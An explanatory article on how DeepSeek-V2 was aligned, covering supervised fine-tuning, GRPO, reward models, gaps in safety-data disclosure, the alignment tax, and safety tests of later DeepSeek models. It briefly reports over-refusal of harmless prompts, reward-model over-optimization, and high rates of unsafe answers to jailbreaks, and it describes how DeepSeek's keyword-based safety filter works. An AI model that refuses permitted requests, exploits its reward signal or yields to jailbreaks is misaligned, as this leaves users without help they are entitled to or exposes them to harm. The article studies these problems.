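# The DeepSeek-V2 Technical Report (May 2024): Alignment Training, Safety Data, the "Alignment Tax" and the Model Licence

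## What was DeepSeek-V2, and how was it aligned?

DeepSeek-V2 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it one fragment at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek, founded in 2023 and owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released it in May 2024. DeepSeek published the model's weights (the learned numbers, or parameters, that determine its output) so that anyone could download and run it. The company also trained the model further to act as a chat assistant, a process usually called alignment. *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025) defines alignment as steering a model toward responses considered correct, helpful or safe within certain guidelines.

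The model has 236 billion parameters, according to DeepSeek, and uses 21 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It can take in 128,000 tokens at once. DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens of text and reports that this cost 42.5% less than training its predecessor, DeepSeek 67B. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek-V2 is a Chinese flagship open source Mixture-of-Experts model*, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, while the next cheapest commercial model, Claude 3 Haiku, cost $0.25 and $1.25. DeepSeek's release notes list later versions, including V2.5 in September 2024, V3 in December 2024 and the V4 series in 2026.

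Two design choices keep the running cost low. A "mixture of experts" splits part of the network into many small sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of the parameters are unused for any given token. "Multi-head latent attention" compresses the record the model keeps of earlier text, and DeepSeek reports that this record is 93.3% smaller than in DeepSeek 67B.

DeepSeek described the model in a technical report. This account relies on the model card (the descriptive page DeepSeek posted with the weights), the model's licence, the company's papers on related models, and independent accounts, rather than directly on the report's text.

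### From base model to Chat (SFT)

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Even if it has learned many facts, it can make a poor assistant because it continues a prompt when the user wants an answer. Lambert (2026) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant breeders' rights, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built from the same base model, gave the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stopped.

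DeepSeek trained its base model further with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning (RL), the conventional order at the time. The company said it did this "to fully unleash the model's capabilities", a purpose that concerns performance and does not mention safety.

SFT means further training on example prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. The mechanics resemble those of the original training. For a prompt $q$ and a target answer $o$, training lowers the quantity

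$$L_{SFT}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token of the target answer after the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum falls as the model comes to find the target answer more likely, token by token.

According to Mohanty, V2's SFT stage used 1.5 million examples. This stage produced DeepSeek-V2 Chat (SFT). DeepSeek then reused some of V2's instruction data to train a programming model, released in June 2024 and described in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024). It added a sample of that data to 20,000 code examples and 30,000 mathematics examples to preserve the model's general ability.

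Teaching a model by imitation has limits. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a paper on a later reasoning model, points out that a model trained on narrow or biased examples does worse on unfamiliar prompts and can pick up mistakes from the examples. SFT also presents one fixed answer as the target. Lambert contrasts this with learning from preferences, which works on whole responses and shows the model which of several answers is better and what to avoid.

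### The reward model

RL supplies that kind of signal. The model writes answers, the answers receive scores, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Human judges cannot score every answer in a training run of this size, so developers usually use a reward model instead. This is a separate model that learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, then gives each new answer a numerical score based on the prompt and the answer.

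Within weeks of V2's release, DeepSeek chose to use a reward model in training a sibling, its June 2024 programming model. Code can be scored without a reward model, by running it against test cases and returning 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't. DeepSeek considered this, but some prompts came with too few tests to cover every way the code could fail, so the raw pass-or-fail signal would have been noisy. It trained a reward model on code preference data and used that model's scores instead.

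However, a reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert warns that training against such a proxy is prone to over-optimization, where the scores can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Any RL method for language models therefore needs some way to limit how far training changes the model, and DeepSeek's method has two.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for the reinforcement learning stage of V2's training. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* describes its own use of GRPO as "the same as what DeepSeek-V2 uses". Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) had introduced the method a few months earlier in *DeepSeekMath*, for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. GRPO is a simpler variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that most developers then used for this stage.

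Both algorithms depend on the advantage, which measures how much better an answer was than expected. The reward alone can't show this, because a reward of 0.6 is poor on an easy prompt but may be very good on a hard one. PPO uses an additional model to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO has the model being trained write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards.

For each prompt $q$, the model writes a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$, and the reward model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

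$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers, which receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.354. The best answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.354, or about +1.41, the middle two get 0, and the worst gets about −1.41. Training then makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and does not push the middle two either way. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so a good sentence in a bad answer also becomes less likely.

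Because the formula divides by the spread, only the rewards' relative standing matters. Rewards of 0.51, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.49 would give the same four advantages, so a trivial difference in the reward model's scores can affect GRPO training as much as a large one. If all four answers earned the same reward, none would be above average, and the model would learn nothing from the group about which to prefer.

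The advantages enter the objective that training tries to maximise. In the form that DeepSeek later gave for R1, it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

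The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over prompts and the groups of answers to them. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that wrote it, so a ratio of 1 means the probability hasn't changed. The version above treats each answer as a unit, whereas Shao and colleagues wrote the same objective token by token and averaged over each answer's length.

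Clipping limits how far a single batch of answers can move the model. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$. For the best answer in the example, the first term grows as the answer becomes more likely, until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that, the term stays at 1.2 × 1.41, about 1.70, so raising the ratio further brings no gain. For the worst answer, the gain from making it less likely stops at a ratio of 0.8. The limit is one-sided because the formula takes a minimum. If an update makes the worst answer more likely, the clip does not apply, and the full penalty pushes its probability back down.

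The second restraint works over the whole of training. The term $D_{KL}$ is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, which is usually the SFT model from which RL began. GRPO estimates it as

$$D_{KL} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1.$$

The penalty is zero when the two models give an answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is about 0.19 if the trained model gives an answer twice the probability that the reference model does, and about 1.40 if it gives ten times the probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts against the reward. A high value keeps the model close to its SFT behaviour, while a low one leaves more room both to find better answers and to exploit errors in the reward model.

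*DeepSeekMath* gives an example of realistic settings, though its model was a small fraction of V2's size. Shao and colleagues used about 144,000 questions, had the model generate 64 answers to each, and set $\beta$ to 0.04. They updated the model only once after each round of generating answers, so the ratio $\rho_i$ was still 1 when the update began and the clipping had little effect. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test whose questions were not part of the RL training.

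### What GRPO saves, and how it compares with PPO

PPO's additional model, the value model, predicts the remaining reward from a partly written answer. The advantage depends on how the actual result compares with that prediction. Shao and colleagues give two reasons for removing the value model. One is that the prediction is hard to learn, because the reward model usually scores only the finished answer and the value model has to predict that score from every point in the answer.

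The other reason is memory, because the value model is typically about as large as the model being trained. At two bytes per parameter, V2's weights alone take up roughly 472 gigabytes, and DeepSeek specifies eight 80-gigabyte GPUs just to run the model at that precision. A value model of the same size would need as much space again for its weights, and a good deal more for the intermediate quantities of training, because PPO trains the value model alongside the main one, while the reward and reference models stay frozen. GRPO replaces the value model with the average score of a group of answers. The model must therefore write a whole group of answers for every prompt, and if the group is small, the average is only a rough estimate of the expected score.

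It is less clear whether GRPO also trains better models. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, say it performs comparably to PPO and is more efficient. In the supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, DeepSeek compared the two directly on the MATH task, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its $\lambda$ setting was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but came close when $\lambda$ was 1.0.

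The test covered only one task and one fairly small model, and DeepSeek, which ran it, had invented GRPO. Even so, the finding counts against any claim that GRPO performs much better than PPO. DeepSeek argues for GRPO on practical grounds, saying that PPO can match it after careful tuning, but that the tuning takes computation and the value model uses memory. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how far the advantage estimate relies on the value model's intermediate predictions rather than the reward actually received. PPO did best with $\lambda$ at 1.0, where it relies least on the value model, the component that GRPO leaves out.

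The RL stage produced DeepSeek-V2 Chat (RL). The model card lists only this model and the base model for download. Chat (SFT) appears there only in the tables of test results, so anyone who wants to separate the effect of RL from that of SFT has to start from DeepSeek's own scores.

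## What is known about the safety data, and what is missing?

Safety data is the part of the training material meant to change how a model handles harmful requests. In SFT, a developer can pair risky prompts with refusals or careful answers, and in RL, the developer can reward safer answers. Before either stage, the developer can also filter unwanted text out of the base model's training data.

The public record on V2's safety data and testing is thin. Mohanty's figure of 1.5 million SFT examples covers the whole set, and DeepSeek does not state in the model card how many of them dealt with safety, how the RL reward treated safety, or what the company filtered out beforehand. The card's results tables cover knowledge, reasoning, code, mathematics and conversation, but include no safety benchmark. One test is called AlignBench, but the scores given for it are for Chinese reasoning and Chinese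 language.

People who find V2 through its download page see no safety results, because the model card there doesn't include any. A model card is a summary, so this is not evidence that the technical report also leaves them out.

### Why the weight on safety matters

DeepSeek later gave some detail about the safety reward for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the company trained one reward model on answers ranked for helpfulness and another on answers ranked for harmlessness. The RL data included 12,000 questions about harmlessness, roughly 8% of the total.

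If a developer gives the same answer both kinds of score, it has to decide how much each one counts. An invented example shows the effect; none of its numbers come from a DeepSeek model. Suppose a user asks a risky question and the model writes two answers. Answer A is detailed and dangerous, and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. Answer B is cautious, and scores 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward is

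$$r = h + w s,$$

where $h$ is the helpfulness score, $s$ is the safety score and $w$ is the weight on safety. With equal weights ($w = 1$), B wins by 1.3 to 1.0. With a safety weight of 0.25, A wins by 0.925 to 0.625. The data and both reward models are the same in the two cases, yet training pushes the model in opposite directions.

Training switches from favouring the dangerous answer to favouring the cautious one at a safety weight of 0.625. GRPO makes the switch abrupt, because in a group of two answers any difference in the total scores gives advantages of +1 and −1. Training therefore favours the cautious answer at a weight of 0.63 and the dangerous one just as strongly at 0.62. The switch is less abrupt in larger groups, but readers still can't infer much about the result from the number of safety examples unless the developer also publishes the weights and the scale of the scores.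 If helpfulness ran from 0 to 10 and safety from 0 to 1, equal weights would leave safety with very little influence.

### What an outsider would need

To judge V2's safety data, an outside researcher would need at least the following:

- The harm categories. A model that has learned to refuse questions about weapons may still write discriminatory text.
- The languages. Safety training can work much better in some languages than in others. In DeepSeek's own tests of V3 without an external filter, the model had a safety score of 75.3% across 50 languages but only 50.4% in Somali.
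- Who labelled the examples, and under what instructions. Labellers decide what counts as a safe answer, and people in different countries or professions may decide differently.
- The refusal policy, meaning which requests the model should decline and which it should answer with a warning. Without it, a researcher can't tell a training failure from a deliberate choice.
- Test results for the finished model, ideally before and after safety training.

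In its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models assessed whether DeepSeek disclosed facts of this kind about V3 and R1. DeepSeek earned no points on the ten indicators about where its data came from and who produced it. Those indicators include the sources of newly written human data, the instructions given to the people who wrote it, and their pay and protections. DeepSeek also earned no points for disclosing the mix of languages in its data.

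DeepSeek did earn points for naming its data-processing methods and their purposes. In a disclosure that Stanford CRFM quotes, DeepSeek says it uses automatic filters to remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and potentially infringing material from its raw data, and combines algorithms with manual review to limit the effect of statistical biases on the model's values. It got no point for technique because it doesn't explain how the filters work. It is unclear, for example, whether a filter for violence would also remove news reports about a war. The disclosure comes from an assessment of later models, so it doesn't establish what DeepSeek filtered from V2's pre-training text.

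### DeepSeek's safety report on R1

DeepSeek gave much more detail in a safety report in the R1 supplement, published in 2025. For its in-house test, the company sorted risks into 28 categories under four headings: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical problems. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each category and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek compared a sample of the labels with human judgments and found agreement above 95%.

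DeepSeek tested V3 and R1 alone and with the external filter it runs on its own service. The filter checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with 11 safety standards, and the service can withdraw the answer if V3 finds a violation. DeepSeek repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. It drew these from a collection of 2,232 templates. The last row of the table shows results on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer.

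| Test | V3 alone | V3 with filter | R1 alone | R1 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, direct questions | 17.6% | 5.3% | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Refusals, direct questions | 8.1% | 25.4% | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | 36.4% | 2.3% | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Refusals, jailbreaks | 8.9% | 46.5% | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| HarmBench safety score | 67.0 | 96.0 | 35.0 | 89.3 |

Much of the safety of DeepSeek's service comes from the filter. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without it, so the unfiltered results are the relevant ones for open-weights use. DeepSeek acknowledges the problem and advises developers who deploy R1 to add a similar filter. However, DeepSeek's filter also makes refusals much more common, including on direct questions.

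On the direct questions, V3 on its own gave unsafe answers less often than GPT-4o (22.0%) but more often than Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B (13.8%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (10.7%). The comparison is not quite even, because DeepSeek treats other companies' results as including whatever filters those companies use.

The HarmBench scores also need care because one overall score combines failures as different as reproducing song lyrics and helping with a violent crime. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak result to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 did not refuse. On five other public safety benchmarks, V3 scored between 95.3% and 97.1%, so the choice of test makes a large difference.

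Copyright can't explain all of R1's weakness, though. Without the filter, 28.9% of its answers on illegal and criminal behaviour were unsafe, the highest share of any model in the comparison. With the filter, the share was 6.6%. DeepSeek writes that R1 "performs exceptionally well" in this category.

The R1 supplement covers several items on the outsider's list. It gives the test's harm categories, languages and results. The 11 standards also work as a rough refusal policy for the service. They forbid advice on crime and self-harm, but they also require answers to follow local policies and laws, and forbid teaching users to get around network restrictions.

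The training data is much less clear. DeepSeek divides R1's roughly 800,000 SFT examples into mathematics, code, science, logic and "general", with no separate count for safety. The 28 categories describe what the company tested, and it may have trained the model on different ones.

### Independent tests of V3 and R1

Outside researchers have also tested these two models, with mixed results. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a set of 3,100 test cases from a Chinese standard for generative AI services. They measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer in Chinese and in English. They scored four of the standard's five main risk categories, leaving out the last because judging it required specialist knowledge.

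V3 ranked fourth of the five non-reasoning Chinese models in the comparison. Its rate of unsafe answers in Chinese, averaged across the four categories, was about 9.3%, against 3.6% for Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 18.9% for ByteDance's Doubao, which ranked last. R1 did worse than V3 in every category in both languages, averaging about 22% in Chinese and 62% in English. V3's average in English was about 13%. Ying and colleagues report an average gap of 21.7 percentage points between the languages, but nearly all of it comes from R1.

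Their jailbreak results conflict with DeepSeek's. In their tests, V3 gave unsafe answers to 95% to 100% of jailbreak prompts in most categories, and R1 generally did somewhat better. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 did worse, giving unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts compared with 36.4% for V3. The two teams used different questions and jailbreaks, which could explain the conflict. Either way, a single jailbreak figure is a poor guide to how a model will respond to other attacks.

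Ying and colleagues suggest that V3's weakness may stem from a low-cost training method that neglected safety. This is a guess, because their experiments measured the model's answers and did not examine its training.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested the same two models for the telecoms company China Unicom. On multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, V3 was right 84.17% of the time and R1 71.41%. The best of the 12 models, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, reached 91.13%. When the researchers asked risky questions directly, V3 refused 59.83% of them, the lowest rate of any model compared, but they judged only 0.43% of V3's answers harmful and none of R1's.

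That harm rate is far below the 17.6% of answers that DeepSeek reported as unsafe for V3, but the two tests used different questions and definitions. DeepSeek's judge classed each answer as safe, unsafe or refused, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured refusal and harm separately, so an answer could be neither a refusal nor harmful.

The standard behind a test also affects what a low score means. In one multiple-choice question, Zhang and colleagues ask whether someone is inciting secession by posting "evidence" that Ren'ai Reef, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, belongs to the Philippines. The reference answer is yes, but V3 answered no. Under the Chinese standard this is a safety error, but a researcher elsewhere might see it as a reasonable answer to a political question. Ying and colleagues' test set also follows Chinese rules and has a category for violations of "core socialist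 values".

All three sets of results show V3 performing poorly on discrimination. It was V3's worst category in DeepSeek's test (20.3% unsafe without the filter) and in both languages in Ying and colleagues' test. In Zhang and colleagues' test, V3 refused only 23.86% of the risky questions about discrimination, compared with 86.47% of those about violations of values. This is the best-supported finding about V3's safety because the tests agree despite using such different methods.

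None of these tests was run on V2. V3 has 671 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as V2, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, up from 8.1 trillion. DeepSeek also generated the reasoning examples in V3's SFT data with an internal version of R1, a model it developed after V2. V2 may have been weak on discrimination too, but the tests of V3 can't show whether it was.

### What DeepSeek disclosed with V4

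DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with a technical report and a new model card, which includes a section on data (DeepSeek, 2026). The company states there that it trains on public and licensed text and screens out personal information as far as it can. It also says that its research team produces the question-and-answer pairs for the later training, and that a small portion of these may draw on anonymised user input. This partly answers the question of who writes the examples. The card deals mainly with privacy and legal compliance, and has no harm categories or safety results.

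The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the model's training and evaluation at length. The tests cover knowledge, reasoning, code, long documents, Chinese writing, web search and office work, among other things, but none is a safety benchmark.

DeepSeek also changed how it scores answers that a simple rule can't check. V4 now judges these answers itself using written scoring guides called rubrics, instead of relying on a separate reward model that gives each answer a single number. RL improves V4's judging along with its answers. The balance between helpfulness and safety could therefore depend on the wording of the rubrics as well as on any numerical weight. DeepSeek's description of the method doesn't include the rubrics, so outsiders still can't see how the company balances the two.

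The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the larger V4 model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It published findings on capability and cost, but no results on harmful requests or jailbreaks.

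## How large was the alignment tax?

An alignment tax is the loss of performance on standard tests that comes with training a model to follow human preferences. Reinforcement learning lowered DeepSeek-V2's scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points and raised its scores on five tests of code and mathematics. By a rough estimate, only two of the four drops are larger than chance would explain. DeepSeek's figures also don't show how much of the loss came from safety training.

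### Where the term comes from

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, described a general concern that aligned models might be weaker than unaligned ones. The team's first measurements used a prompt instead of RL. They put 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each task and compared scores with and without them. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a language test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but changing the format of the questions affected scores much more.

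Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that RL itself caused an alignment tax. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 with PPO against a reward model, its scores fell on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. They considered this a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a high tax gives people a reason to use the unaligned model.

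To remedy this, they mixed RL updates with further training on the original pretraining text. This reduced the score losses on every test and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which $\beta$ controls in GRPO, worked less well. It reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores.

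### V2's scores before and after RL

DeepSeek's model card gives scores for the base model, Chat (SFT) and Chat (RL). The last column below shows the effect of the RL stage. Scores are percentages, except for AlignBench, which is scored out of 10.

| Test | What it measures | Base | SFT | RL | SFT to RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge, in English | 78.5 | 78.4 | 77.8 | −0.6 |
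| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks, in English | 78.9 | 81.3 | 79.7 | −1.6 |
| C-Eval | Multiple-choice exams, in Chinese | 81.7 | 80.9 | 78.0 | −2.9 |
| CMMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge, in Chinese | 84.0 | 82.4 | 81.6 | −0.8 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 48.8 | 76.8 | 81.1 | +4.3 |
| MBPP | Basic Python problems | 66.6 | 70.4 | 72.0 | +1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems | – | 28.7 | 32.5 | +3.8 |
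| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 79.2 | 90.8 | 92.2 | +1.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 43.6 | 52.7 | 53.9 | +1.2 |
| AlignBench | Open-ended answers, in Chinese | – | 7.74 | 7.91 | +0.17 |

Of the benchmarks in the table, AlignBench comes closest to measuring what RL was meant to improve, because it covers the open-ended requests that people make of an assistant. The gain there moved V2 past Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4.0, which scored 7.89.

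RL raised V2's average score on the nine percentage tests by 0.7 points, so there was no alignment tax on that measure. On the first four tests alone, it lowered the average by 1.5 points. Whether there was a tax depends on what the model is used for, because RL made V2 worse at answering exam questions in Chinese but better at programming.

Averages can hide large differences between tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured the effect of a form of direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The loss was undetectable on an information-extraction task (0.55 points), but it was 3.52 points on a task involving JSON, a structured data format, and 30.16 points on a "router" task. V2's card has only ten tests, and a skill that none of them covers could have declined more.

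### How much could be chance?

A test is a sample of the questions that someone might have asked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. For two scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ on tests of $n$ questions, a rough 95% margin for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

GSM8K has 1,319 questions. With scores of 90.8% and 92.2%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.1 points, so the 1.4-point rise is within it. The next table gives the same calculation for the other tests, assuming that DeepSeek used the full standard test sets.

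| Test | Questions (approx.) | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,000 | −0.6 | ±1.0 |
| BBH | 6,500 | −1.6 | ±1.4 |
| C-Eval | 12,300 | −2.9 | ±1.0 |
| CMMLU | 11,500 | −0.8 | ±1.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | +4.3 | ±8.8 |
| MBPP | 500 | +1.6 | ±5.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | +1.4 | ±2.1 |
| MATH | 5,000 | +1.2 | ±2.0 |

Only the falls on BBH and C-Eval exceed the margin. The C-Eval result depends on the assumption about which questions DeepSeek used, because many developers use the benchmark's validation set of about 1,350 questions instead. With that set, the margin would be about 3.0 points, slightly larger than the fall. The biggest rise in the table, on HumanEval, is seven more problems solved out of 164. LiveCodeBench would need more than 1,100 problems for its rise to exceed the margin, and the period DeepSeek chose has only a few hundred.

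These margins are probably too wide, though, because they ignore the fact that both models answered the same questions. The right margin depends on how many answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. On GSM8K, RL produced a net gain of about 18 correct answers. If it fixed 28 answers and spoiled 10, the gain would be nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If it fixed 78 and spoiled 60, the gain would be only about one and a half standard errors. DeepSeek's model card doesn't give results for each question, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

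All five code and mathematics scores rose after RL and the other four scores fell, which would be unlikely if RL had no effect on either group. This is weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would provide, because the tests within each group overlap in what they measure.

Scores can also be off because of how a developer runs the test. When DeepSeek retested the same V2 base model for its V3 release with an updated evaluation setup, it scored 43.3 instead of 48.8 on HumanEval and 81.6 instead of 79.2 on GSM8K. Both differences are larger than the changes from RL on those tests. The base scores on MMLU, BBH, C-Eval and CMMLU changed by 0.3 points or less. The falls on BBH and C-Eval therefore look more reliable than the rises on HumanEval and GSM8K.

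### Which model is the baseline?

The size of the tax also depends on the starting point. BBH fell by 1.6 points from Chat (SFT) to Chat (RL), but the final score of 79.7 is still above the base model's 78.9, so someone comparing the two models that DeepSeek offers for download would see a small gain. On the Chinese tests, the loss is larger when measured from the base model than from Chat (SFT), at 3.7 points instead of 2.9 on C-Eval and 2.4 instead of 0.8 on CMMLU.

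Comparing the chat models with the base model is less reliable than comparing them with each other. Developers often score a base model on multiple-choice questions by checking which option it gives the highest probability, whereas a chat model may have to write out its answer. Askell and colleagues' experience with Lambada suggests that such differences can affect scores more than alignment does. Some of the rise on HumanEval during the SFT stage, from 48.8 to 76.8, may likewise come from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

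### Alignment tax and safety tax

A safety tax is the part of the loss that safety training causes. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give a formal definition for reasoning models. If $J(\theta_0)$ is the model's average score on harmless reasoning problems before safety training and $J(\theta)$ is its score afterwards, the tax is

$$T = \max\big(J(\theta_0) - J(\theta),\ 0\big).$$

A model that improves pays no tax, however much better it might have become without the safety training.

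Applying the definition to V2 would require two RL runs from the same SFT model, one with safety data and one without. DeepSeek's card reports only one run, which combined several training aims. V2's loss on C-Eval could have come from safety training, from rewarding a more agreeable style, from the emphasis on code and mathematics, or from a mix of these. The safety tax could even have exceeded 2.9 points, because other parts of the training may have raised the score and hidden some of the loss.

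DeepSeek (2024) reported an overall safety score of 82.6% for the later version V2.5, up from 74.4% for the June version of V2. The rate of "safety spillover", where safety rules affect ordinary requests, fell from 11.3% to 4.6%. These are internal scores, but they suggest V2.5 was safer and less prone to needless refusals. In DeepSeek's later tests, V2.5 also beat the May version of V2 by 80.6 to 78.2 on MMLU and by 80.6 to 57.7 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

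So a safer model in the same family was also more capable. But V2.5 combined DeepSeek's chat and programming models, and its training differed in more than alignment. The safety comparison also uses the June version as its baseline, while the capability comparison uses the May version. The results are evidence against the idea that a safer model must score worse overall, but they can't isolate the effect of V2.5's safety training on its capabilities.

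### What safety training can cost on its own

Huang, Hu and colleagues have since measured the safety tax directly in *Safety Tax* (2025). They fine-tuned three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built on the same Qwen model from Alibaba, each on 1,000 safety examples for five passes through the data. In one kind of example, "DirectRefusal", the model gives a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then refuses. In the other, "SafeChain", it reasons at length before it answers. They then counted harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts and measured accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

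| Model | GPQA before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers: before, DirectRefusal, SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4%, 0.8%, 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7%, 6.3%, 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 29.5%, 1.2%, 30.5% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered scores by about 15 points for two of the models and 23 for the third. s1.1 lost an average of 31 points on GPQA and two mathematics tests, which left it worse than the ordinary Qwen model it was built from. SafeChain lowered scores less but also improved safety less. With SafeChain, LIMO lost 8 points and became no safer.

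These losses are many times larger than V2's, but Huang and colleagues tested much harsher conditions. They used SFT on safety examples alone, with models whose long reasoning is easy to disrupt. A developer that mixes safety examples with other material, as DeepSeek did in R1's RL stage, should expect a smaller loss.

Other methods have produced losses closer to V2's. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding alignment material before the chat stages and found that average scores across seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points, with little change on MMLU or IFEval. The paper calls this a "minimal" safety tax. V2's losses are also minimal by that standard, though they might still matter to a developer competing for first place on a leaderboard.

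### Why some safety data does more damage

Huang and colleagues found that training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point, compared with 7 and 8 points for the other models. The SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and the researchers suggested that training on familiar kinds of text may do less harm.

Xie, Huang and colleagues tested that idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They had the model they were about to train, a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, rewrite each safety example in its own words. Where a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they used the original text instead. They then trained the model as usual. With the original DirectRefusal data, average accuracy on four reasoning and knowledge tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten data, it fell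 only to 48.7%, while the share of safe answers was nearly as high (96.3%, against 99.5%).

Xie and colleagues also varied the mismatch gradually in two further experiments. In the first, as they added more of the original safety examples, the model's answers to mathematics problems grew less like its earlier ones, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In the second, they kept the number of examples at 600 and raised the proportion that the model had rewritten from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Rewriting helped less on another safety dataset, STAR-1, where it recovered only 3.4 points of a 17-point loss.

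They also found that ten DirectRefusal examples raised the average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%. It seems the model could already identify harmful requests and needed little training to start refusing them. The other 990 examples added about 10 points, so a large part of the usual training may bring little benefit. But even ten examples made the model refuse about half the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous.

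### Why RL tends to forget less than SFT

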